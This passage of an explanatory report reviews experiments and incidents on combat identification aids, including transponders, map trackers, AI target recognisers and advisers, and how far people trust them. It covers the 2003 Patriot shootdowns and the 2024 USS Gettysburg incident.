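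It also matters which figure people get. A soldier who learns that 80% of friends' transponders work still doesn't know how often "unknown" means an enemy, which could be 83% of the time on a conventional battlefield and 9% on a crowded street. In Du and colleagues' experiment, predictive values helped people more than detection rates did. But predictive values depend on how many people nearby are enemies or civilians. A rifle-mounted device can't measure that, though a commander might be able to estimate it before a patrol.

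Wang and colleagues' second experiment tested whether it matters that laboratory aids and real prototypes differ in how the soldier activates them and how they present the answer. These differences changed people's trust in the aid but generally not their reliance on it. The Canadian project also concluded that an aid the soldier activates by hand should confirm that it has been activated. If the aid signals "unknown" only by leaving a light off, a soldier can't tell whether the target hasn't replied or the query was never sent.

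Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) studied how a display should present the aid's reliability. One design used a graphic that became dimmer and more degraded as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. Some displays combined this information with the aid's answer and others kept the two apart. The degrading graphic improved participants' sensitivity, and the combined displays led to more appropriate reliance on the aid. People who give each "unknown" answer the right weight will separate friends from enemies better overall, even though the display doesn't improve their eyesight.

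### Showing soldiers where their friends are

In blue-force tracking, friendly units report their positions over a network, and each user sees them as blue symbols on a map. Unlike with a transponder aid, the soldier doesn't have to query anyone, but the map shows each unit only at its last reported position.

Bryant and Smith compared the two aids in a modified video game. Twenty-four defence research staff and students played an infantry soldier guarding a checkpoint while computer-controlled figures walked past one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in weapon, uniform, walk and whether they were aiming a rifle. Each person did the task with no aid, with a light on the rifle that turned blue for a friend, and with a hand-held map that showed friends as blue dots.

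Both aids worked perfectly in this experiment and helped by about the same amount. Participants shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than with none. Bryant and Smith's statistics imply that the share of friends shot fell by about 8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, all 24 volunteers had the map, but it sometimes ran 10 seconds late. They did one block with a live map, one with an undisclosed delay, one with a delay they knew about, and a final one with a live map again. The delay didn't significantly change how many enemies they shot, but it raised the share of friends they shot by about 18 percentage points, calculated the same way, and made them more willing to fire at anyone. The delay had the same effects whether or not participants knew about it.

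That increase is about twice the reduction from the live map in the first experiment, so a map 10 seconds out of date may well be worse than none, though the second experiment had no unaided condition to confirm this. A soldier walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in 10 seconds, so a friend could step into view where the map showed nobody. Participants presumably took the missing dot as a sign of an enemy, as a soldier might when a device reports "unknown".

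The failure of the warning seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, but the two disclosures may require different responses. People who know that "unknown" is often wrong can demand more visual evidence before firing, whereas people who know that the dots are 10 seconds old have to work out where each friend has gone since, while watching for the next target. The order of the blocks may also have played a part, because the warning always came after a block in which participants had used the late map without knowing it was late, which gave them time to form habits they then had to break.

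### How far students and simulators stand in for combat

No one shot back in any of these experiments, and the rules were much simpler than in war. Targets in Bryant and Smith's game appeared one at a time, and half were friends and half were enemies, because one of each followed every path. Two-thirds of Kogler's targets were enemies. With no civilians and so many enemies, "unknown" was a fairly good reason to fire, so the experiments can't show how soldiers would respond to "unknown" where it usually means a civilian.

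The experimenters also used instructions to set the stakes. Participants in Bryant and Smith's pilot studies were too cautious because they worried about shooting friends, so the instructions for the main experiments said that the enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage. Kogler likewise added the rules of engagement after comments in a pilot test. The share of friends that people shot therefore depends partly on the instructions, and it isn't a reliable forecast of how often soldiers would shoot friends in combat. The differences between aids are more informative because participants heard the same instructions in every condition.

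Fear and expectation would probably change behaviour too. In another experiment from the Canadian project, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions described a general threat, they reported more enemies but identified the real ones no more accurately, and they mistook friends and neutral people for enemies slightly more often. A soldier who expects an attack may therefore be more likely than a student at a desk to read "unknown" as "enemy".

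The Canadian researchers wanted to check their findings in the field. Bryant looked into collecting data at Bold Quest Plus, a combat identification exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008, but he could not measure people's performance directly there. The forward air controllers, who make many of the key identification decisions, were helping to run the exercise and contributed no data. Organizers of other exercises were reluctant to change their plans for an experiment, and the project cancelled its field evaluation.

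Kogler's study comes closest to combat because trained soldiers fired real weapons under time pressure. But it had only 12 participants, and although they never shot at a friend in 180 chances, they were using an aid that recognized every friend. Laboratory results with a perfect aid are weak evidence of what would happen in units whose batteries fail or whose allies use other equipment.

### What armies put into service

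The US Army fielded tracking systems more widely than transponders. From 2002 it fitted vehicles bound for Iraq with a computer, a satellite antenna and a GPS receiver that together showed crews where friendly units were. According to Bryant and Smith, the positions shown by such systems are typically several minutes old. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres in three minutes. Positions that old may be good enough for planning a route, but a gunner can't use them to determine whether the vehicle in the sight is friendly.

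Bryant and Smith attribute the slow progress of ground transponders to their cost, size and weight, and to interference from clutter on the ground. Aircraft have fewer of these problems and have carried transponders for much longer, though air defence crews have still shot down friendly aircraft. The successor to BCIS, the Battlefield Target Identification Device, combined the query with a data link that updated friends' positions in under 10 seconds. That counted as timely for vehicles, but it is close to the delay that did so much harm on a simulated soldier's map.

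Identification aids for infantry took longer to develop. Kogler described ICIDS in 2003 as still in development, and eight years later Bryant and Smith wrote that the technology to equip individual soldiers didn't yet exist. The American company Cubic developed a rifle scope that bounces a coded laser message off optical tags on a soldier's clothing, according to Shephard Media's *Cubic DCID-TALON completes assessment*. If the tags return the code, the word "FRIEND" flashes in the scope. If the target has no tags, the scope shows a question mark, which confirms that the query went out, as an unlit light would not. But the soldier still has to work out whether the figure is an enemy, a civilian or an ally without tags. To narrow that down, an aid would have to recognize enemies, for example from camera images.

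## AI target recognition and AI advice on who is a threat

An image-based recogniser, unlike a transponder aid, needs no cooperation from the target. Engineers train it on labelled pictures, and it then scores each object in a camera, radar or sonar image for how closely it resembles, say, an enemy tank. If the score passes a threshold, the display marks the object with a box or a label. A recogniser can therefore point out an enemy, but it can also mislabel a friend or a civilian as one.

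An object at twice the range covers a quarter as many pixels, and fog, dust or darkness hides detail, so an AI recogniser's ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) falls with distance and poor visibility. Unfamiliar scenes are harder to allow for. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) wrote in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* that target classifiers performed poorly in complex, changing surroundings that training images can't fully represent. A recogniser's score may mean something different in a new country than it did on the test range, unlike an encrypted "friend" reply.

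People can also easily misread the score as the probability that the target is an enemy. If half the vehicles in a test were hostile, and 90% of the vehicles with a certain score were hostile, then that score multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by nine. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is hostile, the same score raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%.

### What armies have published

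As of late 2026, no army appears to have published the hit rate and false alarm rate of a target recogniser in service. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), a study of software that finds naval mines in sonar images, notes that the settings of operational systems are not publicly releasable. Greg Jamieson, who studies combat identification at the University of Toronto, said in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that people won't tell his group how reliable their systems are "because that's sensitive information".

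In a notice titled *Request for Information (RFI)*, the US Army asks companies that make AI programs that recognise targets in radar images for each program's probability of detection, probability of identification and false alarm rate on relevant datasets.

Armies' public statements about AI target recognition are mostly about speed. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025), an army press release from August, describes work to put target recognition software on small drones so that squads can find targets faster. The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2024 report that the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff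 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison doesn't measure how many of the targets were wrong.

A recogniser's false alarm rate may be higher in unfamiliar terrain than in tests. If one vehicle in 100 is hostile and the recogniser detects 95% of hostile vehicles, a rise in the false alarm rate from 2% to 10% would cut the share of its alerts that are correct (the PPV) from 32% to about 9%. An operator who knew only the test figures could not tell that this had happened.

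### Boxes that hint at identity

Some aids only find possible targets and leave the person to decide whether each is a friend or an enemy. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, tested one with 28 soldiers in a virtual environment. Soldiers detected more targets with the aid than without it, especially at night, and were better at telling friend from enemy when the aid had marked the target.

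The researchers also varied whether the aid found enemies more readily, friends more readily, or both equally. When the aid favors one group, its marks give a hint about identity. If it marks 90% of enemies and 60% of friends, a box multiplies the odds that a person is an enemy by 1.5. If a soldier spots someone the aid has not marked, those odds fall by a factor of four, so a missing box is the stronger clue. The soldiers shifted their cutoffs in the right direction, but not far enough. People in the inspection experiments also adjusted too little.

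Jamieson concluded that such aids don't have to be perfect, or even as good as a soldier, as long as a person pulls the trigger and understands the aid's faults. That is reasonable if the person still judges the target independently, but aids can change how readily people see a target. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) gave 12 expert analysts of radar images a recogniser of varying reliability. When it was more reliable, the experts found more of the real targets but also made more false alarms. The aid had made them readier to report a target without making them better at telling targets from clutter.

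Knocton and colleagues found no benefit from an aid that was about as accurate as its users. Seventy people at a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images with software that was right 83% of the time. At one threshold, the software had a false alarm rate of 12% and missed 22% of the mines; at a lower one, it had a false alarm rate of 24% and missed 10%. After some practice, participants were right on 84% of images alone, but on only 81% and 82% with the two versions of the aid. They could have reached about 90% with it if their errors and the software's were independent. With the version that gave more false alarms, their sensitivity (d′) was also significantly lower than when they worked alone.

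Fatigue may harm people's judgement of an aid more than their use of it. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 trained American service members awake for more than 24 hours while they searched sonar images with software that marked possible threats. Their detection accuracy held steady, but their trust in the software fell and their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real missions, such ratings help determine what the navy sends to check or destroy a threat. The participants worked without the software only while they were still alert, so the study can't show whether the software kept their accuracy up.

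### Soldiers who couldn't see the target well

Gardony and colleagues, working for the US Army, tested an aid that estimated how likely a figure was to be an enemy. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers did the task in virtual reality, and the analysis covers 29 of them. A figure walked briskly towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to identify it as friend or enemy by its camouflage while also watching nearby windows for civilians. A box always surrounded the figure, and in some blocks it came with a simulated AI estimate, shown as either a bar that filled up or a row of ten dots.

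The estimates did not make soldiers more accurate overall, as the researchers had expected. When the camouflage was clear, they changed which mistakes soldiers made with distant figures. The table shows how often each answer was wrong:

| Display | "Enemy" wrong, 50 m | "Friend" wrong, 50 m | "Enemy" wrong, 75 m | "Friend" wrong, 75 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
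| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

When soldiers had only the box, they were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to the soldiers' training to avoid friendly fire. When they also had an estimate, they were no longer as cautious about distant figures. Their "enemy" answers were wrong about twice as often, and their "friend" answers were no better. Gardony and colleagues infer that soldiers trusted the AI more when they couldn't see well, much as Kogler's military police said they did when wearing dark goggles.

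The evidence is rather thin. Even with only the box, the gap between the two kinds of error at 75 metres was barely distinguishable from zero, and one interval printed in the paper doesn't contain its own estimate. The design may also have shown the AI at its worst. The AI's estimate became more accurate as the figure approached, but soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, when a figure that started 75 metres away would still have been almost 70 metres away.

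### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest of these experiments, surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. A journal published the study in 2024. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

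Participants changed 23% of their answers after hearing an opinion. The advice was random, so it contradicted them about half the time. They therefore changed at most 46% of the answers it contradicted, and fewer if they also changed some answers it had agreed with. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the share of changed answers by less than 2 percentage points.

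Horowitz and Kahn focused on what people already knew about AI. In their model, people with the least background in AI changed 20% of their answers after AI advice, those with a little more changed 25%, and those with the most changed 16%. They interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much. That is plausible, but the drop among those with the most background is based on few people. Three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on the background index, which runs to 1, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

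Changing an answer can also correct a mistake. Even in practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, the participants were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, so following random advice would lower their accuracy very little.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the original survey. When the AI's advice was wrong and they could have checked it against the picture, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser had been extensively tested, but testing made no such difference to the comparison group.

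Training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also volunteers, answered three years later than the public, and had scored 77% in practice, compared with the public's 52%. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence of over-reliance on automation in a military population, though Kogler had studied the same problem with military police in 2002.

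They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That count seems to include every round in which the AI was right and the person kept their answer, even if the person had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so it may not show a strong bias against the AI. Liu's analysis is better evidence that people waste good advice, because the dermatologists in it took up only about a tenth of the advice that would have corrected them.

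### Random advice from a robot

People deferred to the advice more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but it agreed with participants' first answers in half of the 12 trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether those answers were correct.

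| | Students with a robot in the laboratory | American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Right before the robot spoke | 72% | 65% |
| Reversed their answer when it disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Right after it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answer. It made little difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, or whether it looked human. Even when a machine gave its advice only in a text box, participants reversed 65% of the answers it disagreed with.

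Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The figures support that, but participants' behaviour was sensible given what they believed. A person who is right 72% of the time on a yes-or-no question should switch answers when an independent judge disagrees, if that judge is right more often. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. In both experiments, people were more likely to keep their answer if they were confident in it, and also if it was right.

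The students also had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. Their only clue was how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed in about four of the 12 trials, instead of six. Even with that robot, about one session in six would have had six or more disagreements by chance.

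That helps explain why there was no sign of a cry-wolf effect. In the older alarm experiments, false alarms reduced compliance because people found out about them, either from their score or by looking at a gauge. People who never learn that an alert was false have no reason to respond less to later ones. Targeting may often lack this feedback. Holbrook and colleagues point out that it is hard to measure an AI's accuracy if the military assumes that the people it kills were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. Under that rule, a false alarm that leads to a strike can be recorded as a correct identification, which makes the system's PPV look higher than it is.

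### How much an alert should spell out

An operator can also misunderstand an alert that is true. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, November 2026), 114 people had to watch 24 changing numbers from four simulated delivery drones and click on any that became critical. For half of them, a voice assistant described problems in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. For the others, it took account of what they had learned in a briefing. If they had reason to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, it might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to report something else.

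People understood the shorter alerts well, finding a problem that fitted the alert 95% of the time, compared with 98% for full alerts. They also clicked on it about half a second sooner. Overall, they caught 86% of problems, compared with 79% when the assistant always gave full descriptions. Nearly all the improvement in problems caught came in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems.

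The two assistants also chose different problems to mention, which may have mattered more than terseness. By the later stages of a scene, the one that spelled everything out had in effect used up its time on things its users already knew. It warned of none of the 332 late problems, and its users caught only 47% of them. The terse one warned of 83% of late problems, and its users caught 90%.

Every alert in the experiment was true, so we don't know how people would handle terse false alarms, which would probably be harder to check than detailed ones. A user can tell at a glance that "drone 3, battery low" is false, but after "battery low" has to check four batteries, and may still wonder whether the alert referred to something else. Participants were also more likely to miss problems when an alert could refer to several at once. They caught 97% of the problems that alerts named in full, but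 only 73% of those covered by the vaguest alerts.

### When a mistake would kill someone

In Wiczorek and Meyer's inspection experiment, people seemed to fear missing a target. The experiments about killing suggest that people there fear a false alarm more. Gardony and colleagues' soldiers hesitated to call a clearly visible figure an enemy, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. Some people also distinguish factual questions from moral ones. In the field study behind *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who got a robot's advice on military dilemmas questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, even when they agreed with it.

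Nobody in these experiments could die by waiting, however. Under the rule for when a response is worthwhile, a soldier who thinks shooting a friend is five times as bad as letting an enemy go should fire only if the chance that the figure is an enemy is above 83%. If the figure may be about to shoot, the two mistakes might seem equally bad, and the threshold falls to 50%. A soldier who believes an AI's estimate of 70% should hold fire in the first case and shoot in the second. Gardony and colleagues tried to create some of that pressure by giving each trial a 0.5% chance of ending early with an enemy figure shooting first, but being shot had no consequences for the soldiers outside the game.

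Fear could therefore make soldiers follow a poor recogniser more readily than the volunteers did, and the prospect of killing a comrade could make them ignore a good one. Justin Hollands, who worked on the Canadian detection studies, told Motherboard that the project would go on to field trials with real detection software on real weapons. Those trials could show how often the software is wrong outdoors, but the soldiers still won't be under fire.

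## Air defence: Patriot in 2003 and friendly aircraft shot down since 2024

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence crews had good reason to fear waiting to fire. Intelligence briefings had warned them of missiles with chemical warheads, and their screens sometimes showed a missile heading for their own position. They are known to have fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The three crew members aboard the aircraft died. Many soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War had ignored chemical alarms because so many were false. The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake of acting on false alarms, although they too had seen a great many.

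### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics. It looks for ballistic missiles, which fly in a high arc, and for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself. The system also sends aircraft a coded radio query, known as IFF (identification, friend or foe), and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with the right code. The control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review.

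Two soldiers sit side by side at these screens, in a cabin on a truck. They can select an icon with a joystick to start identifying it, open a data page that shows the target's speed, or ask battalion headquarters what other radars show, but they may not have time. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, writes in *Blue On Blue* that crews had a few minutes at most, and possibly only seconds, to shoot down an incoming missile.

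In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that Patriot's computer is more likely to mistake one object for another because it works in lower, much more cluttered airspace than Safeguard did.

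When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. Later upgrades gave the system some ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds.

There is little documentation of Patriot's mistakes in that war. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" in which automatic mode misclassified friendly aircraft, but none was shot down. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) also refers to incidents with friendly electronic warfare aircraft that were running tests. Hawley says the army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it trusted automatic mode more than it should have.

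### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it was following the published speeds and heights for the approach. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. In the minute or so they had to decide, they sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

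The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that a US military spokesperson, asked in late April what Iraq had launched, listed two types of ballistic missile, FROG rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. If that list is complete, every anti-radiation missile symbol that appeared during the war was a false alarm.

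The Tornado didn't reply to the query because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't indicate. Ground crew had checked the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. There were procedures for flying home with a broken IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it was broken.

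The unanswered IFF query also gave the crew almost no new evidence, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a missile. Meyer and Kuchar's formula for combining an alert with one's own evidence assumes that the two are independent, but here both depended on the same broken transponder.

Coalition aircraft also carried a simpler, unencrypted code, which might have identified the Tornado, but only if the fault had left that part of its IFF working. The battery had not loaded the code, possibly because it had poor contact with headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if they had had a fuller picture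 of the airspace.

Waiting would probably have worked too, since the inquiry concluded that the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation blamed the transponder, found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules, the classification criteria and the training among eight contributory factors.

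### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned them to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission over south-central Iraq. Riggs's army sources say that the Patriot unit Echo Battery saw a symbol for a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and battalion headquarters confirmed it. It didn't look like any false track crews had seen before.

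An officer at headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The commanders' chance to check the target first had depended on someone remembering, within a few seconds, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire.

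Accounts of the track differ. Riggs's sources say the radar displayed White's aircraft as a missile. Hawley says that the track corresponded to no real object, that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars or other equipment, and that the interceptor's own seeker detected the F/A-18 after launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the official finding that two batteries mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. The published summary didn't explain why the batteries misidentified it. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators could hardly have reconstructed the events exactly.

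Riggs writes that pressing one tab would have shown whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone could look. If the track was White's aircraft, its speed would have shown that it was not a missile, but a track created by interference might have had a missile's speed. Interference could also have affected several radars at once, which would make the agreement between batteries weak confirmation.

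Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, did have time to check. White's companion was still flying the other F/A-18 when its symbol on Alpha's screens changed from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Riggs's sources say the officers had orders to launch but held fire while they examined the flight data, and so avoided a second shootdown.

The army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the headquarters officer for not aborting the engagement after launch, when the board believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the army had trained them to do.

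### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

Between the two shootdowns, on 25 March, a Patriot battery classified an American F-16 as hostile but did not fire, StrategyPage reported. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes what was apparently the same encounter, in which a US fighter bombed a Patriot radar that was mistakenly tracking it. The U.S. Army (2004) said that nobody in the battery was hurt.

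A radar was tracking the aircraft, but the pilot mistook the battery it belonged to for an enemy missile site. Each side had a reason to think the other was about to shoot.

### Few missiles and many flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and several could track the same aircraft, so the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two false tracks.

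Patriot batteries also declined to fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today. That makes about 15 real missiles. If each of them appeared on the screen as a missile, the share of missile symbols that were true would depend on how often a friendly flight was misclassified:

| Chance that a flight appears as a missile | Flights that appear as missiles | Share of missile symbols that are real |
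|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 97% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 4% |

The actual figure was probably near the bottom of the table. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks, many of which didn't correspond to any object. Even 200 false tracks would mean that only about 7% of missile symbols were real. His count is rough and includes tracks from the weeks before the war, but a battalion officer was writing daily reports about the problem while Riggs was there. An internal army report, posted online by mistake, said that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion and that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

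The crews fired at very few of these tracks. Of their 11 known engagements, nine were against real missiles, a PPV of 82%. The true figure may be lower, because the total number of launches isn't public and a shot at a false track might leave no wreckage. Still, nearly all of the errors on the screen were filtered out before crews fired. Some tracks may have vanished before anyone could act, or pointed at places the battery didn't have to defend. Operators were also learning to tell false tracks from real ones. In Kuwait, soldiers were watching a missile symbol when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

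This also explains how crews who had seen so many false alarms could still act on one. The track that led to White's death had passed the tests they had learned to apply, so they had reason to think it much more likely than most to be real. Suppose that intercepting a missile aimed at the battery would prevent ten times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft would cause. Under the rule for when to respond, firing is then worthwhile if the chance that the missile is real is above 9%. A typical missile symbol, with a PPV of 7%, falls just short of that, but one with a predicted impact on the battery and confirmation from headquarters would seem to pass easily.

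An average PPV also hides the difference between the two kinds of missile symbol. Nine of the ten ballistic missile tracks that Patriot engaged were real. The only track it is known to have engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A crew that knew Iraq was unlikely to have anti-radiation missiles would have had good reason to demand far more evidence for that symbol than for a ballistic missile symbol.

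The Defense Science Board concluded that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If just 1% of the 41,000 flights had failed to answer a query, about 410 friendly flights would have looked suspicious for that reason alone.

### How the army taught crews to trust the system

All three main accounts criticize the training. The British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on teaching them to recognize false alarms. The Defense Science Board wrote that the army had taught operators to trust the software, and that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a war with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*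 (2003) quotes an army briefing that says officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

Hawley says that after 1991 the army reduced its crews' training and experience and judged them on rote drills. In his view, crews that could follow a procedure but had never seen a hard case were as brittle as the software, and an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

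Hawley had a stake in the verdict, because he had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992. But he put the warning in writing at the time, and a specialist on the team that investigated the shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

The evidence that training caused the shootdowns is indirect, because nobody compared crews trained to trust Patriot with crews trained to doubt it. Alpha Battery's officers presumably had much the same training as Echo's, and they held their fire when they had time to look. The day after White's death, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believe the tracks were friendly aircraft. Training may have set how much the crews trusted Patriot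 at first, but time to check and, in Echo's case, one fatal error changed what they did.

Doubt was also risky, because a crew that hesitated too long over a real missile could have lost the people it was protecting. After Patriot shot down its first Iraqi missile on 20 March, a soldier at the controls told Riggs that he had wondered at first whether it was real. After Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft, the US Air Force, which controlled air defence, required Patriot units to get its permission before every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too fast for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

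The army has since changed how it trains crews and authorizes shots. Trainees now learn how to question a classification, with exercises based on the 2003 incidents, and the army accepts that the system can be wrong. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

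### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The next well-documented case involves a different system, and the inquiry put more of the blame on people. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping protect the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The cruiser fired one missile at each of two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they returned to land. The first missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected. The second missed by one or two plane lengths. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

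The ship's team mistook the jet they hit for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently in several ways, as had Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. Nobody had passed on the IFF problem properly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over the ship's control room without knowing about the fault, and that the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

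How much a missing IFF reply should raise suspicion depends on whether the equipment works. Suppose a working system fails to get a reply from 5% of friendly aircraft, and an enemy never replies. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 20, which would raise a 10% suspicion to about 69%. If the system is getting no replies from anyone, the suspicion should stay at 10%. The Gettysburg's faults were intermittent, so the right level of suspicion would have been somewhere between these figures, and sailors who believed the system was working would have given "unknown" far too much weight.

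They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which was enough to make an unidentified object approaching the ship look hostile. The investigators described "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working, and found that several pieces of information should have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

The ship had less information than usual because it had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. When a voice on the radio asked the ship to stop shooting, people on the carrier group's staff began to suspect what had happened, but the officer in charge of the watch didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

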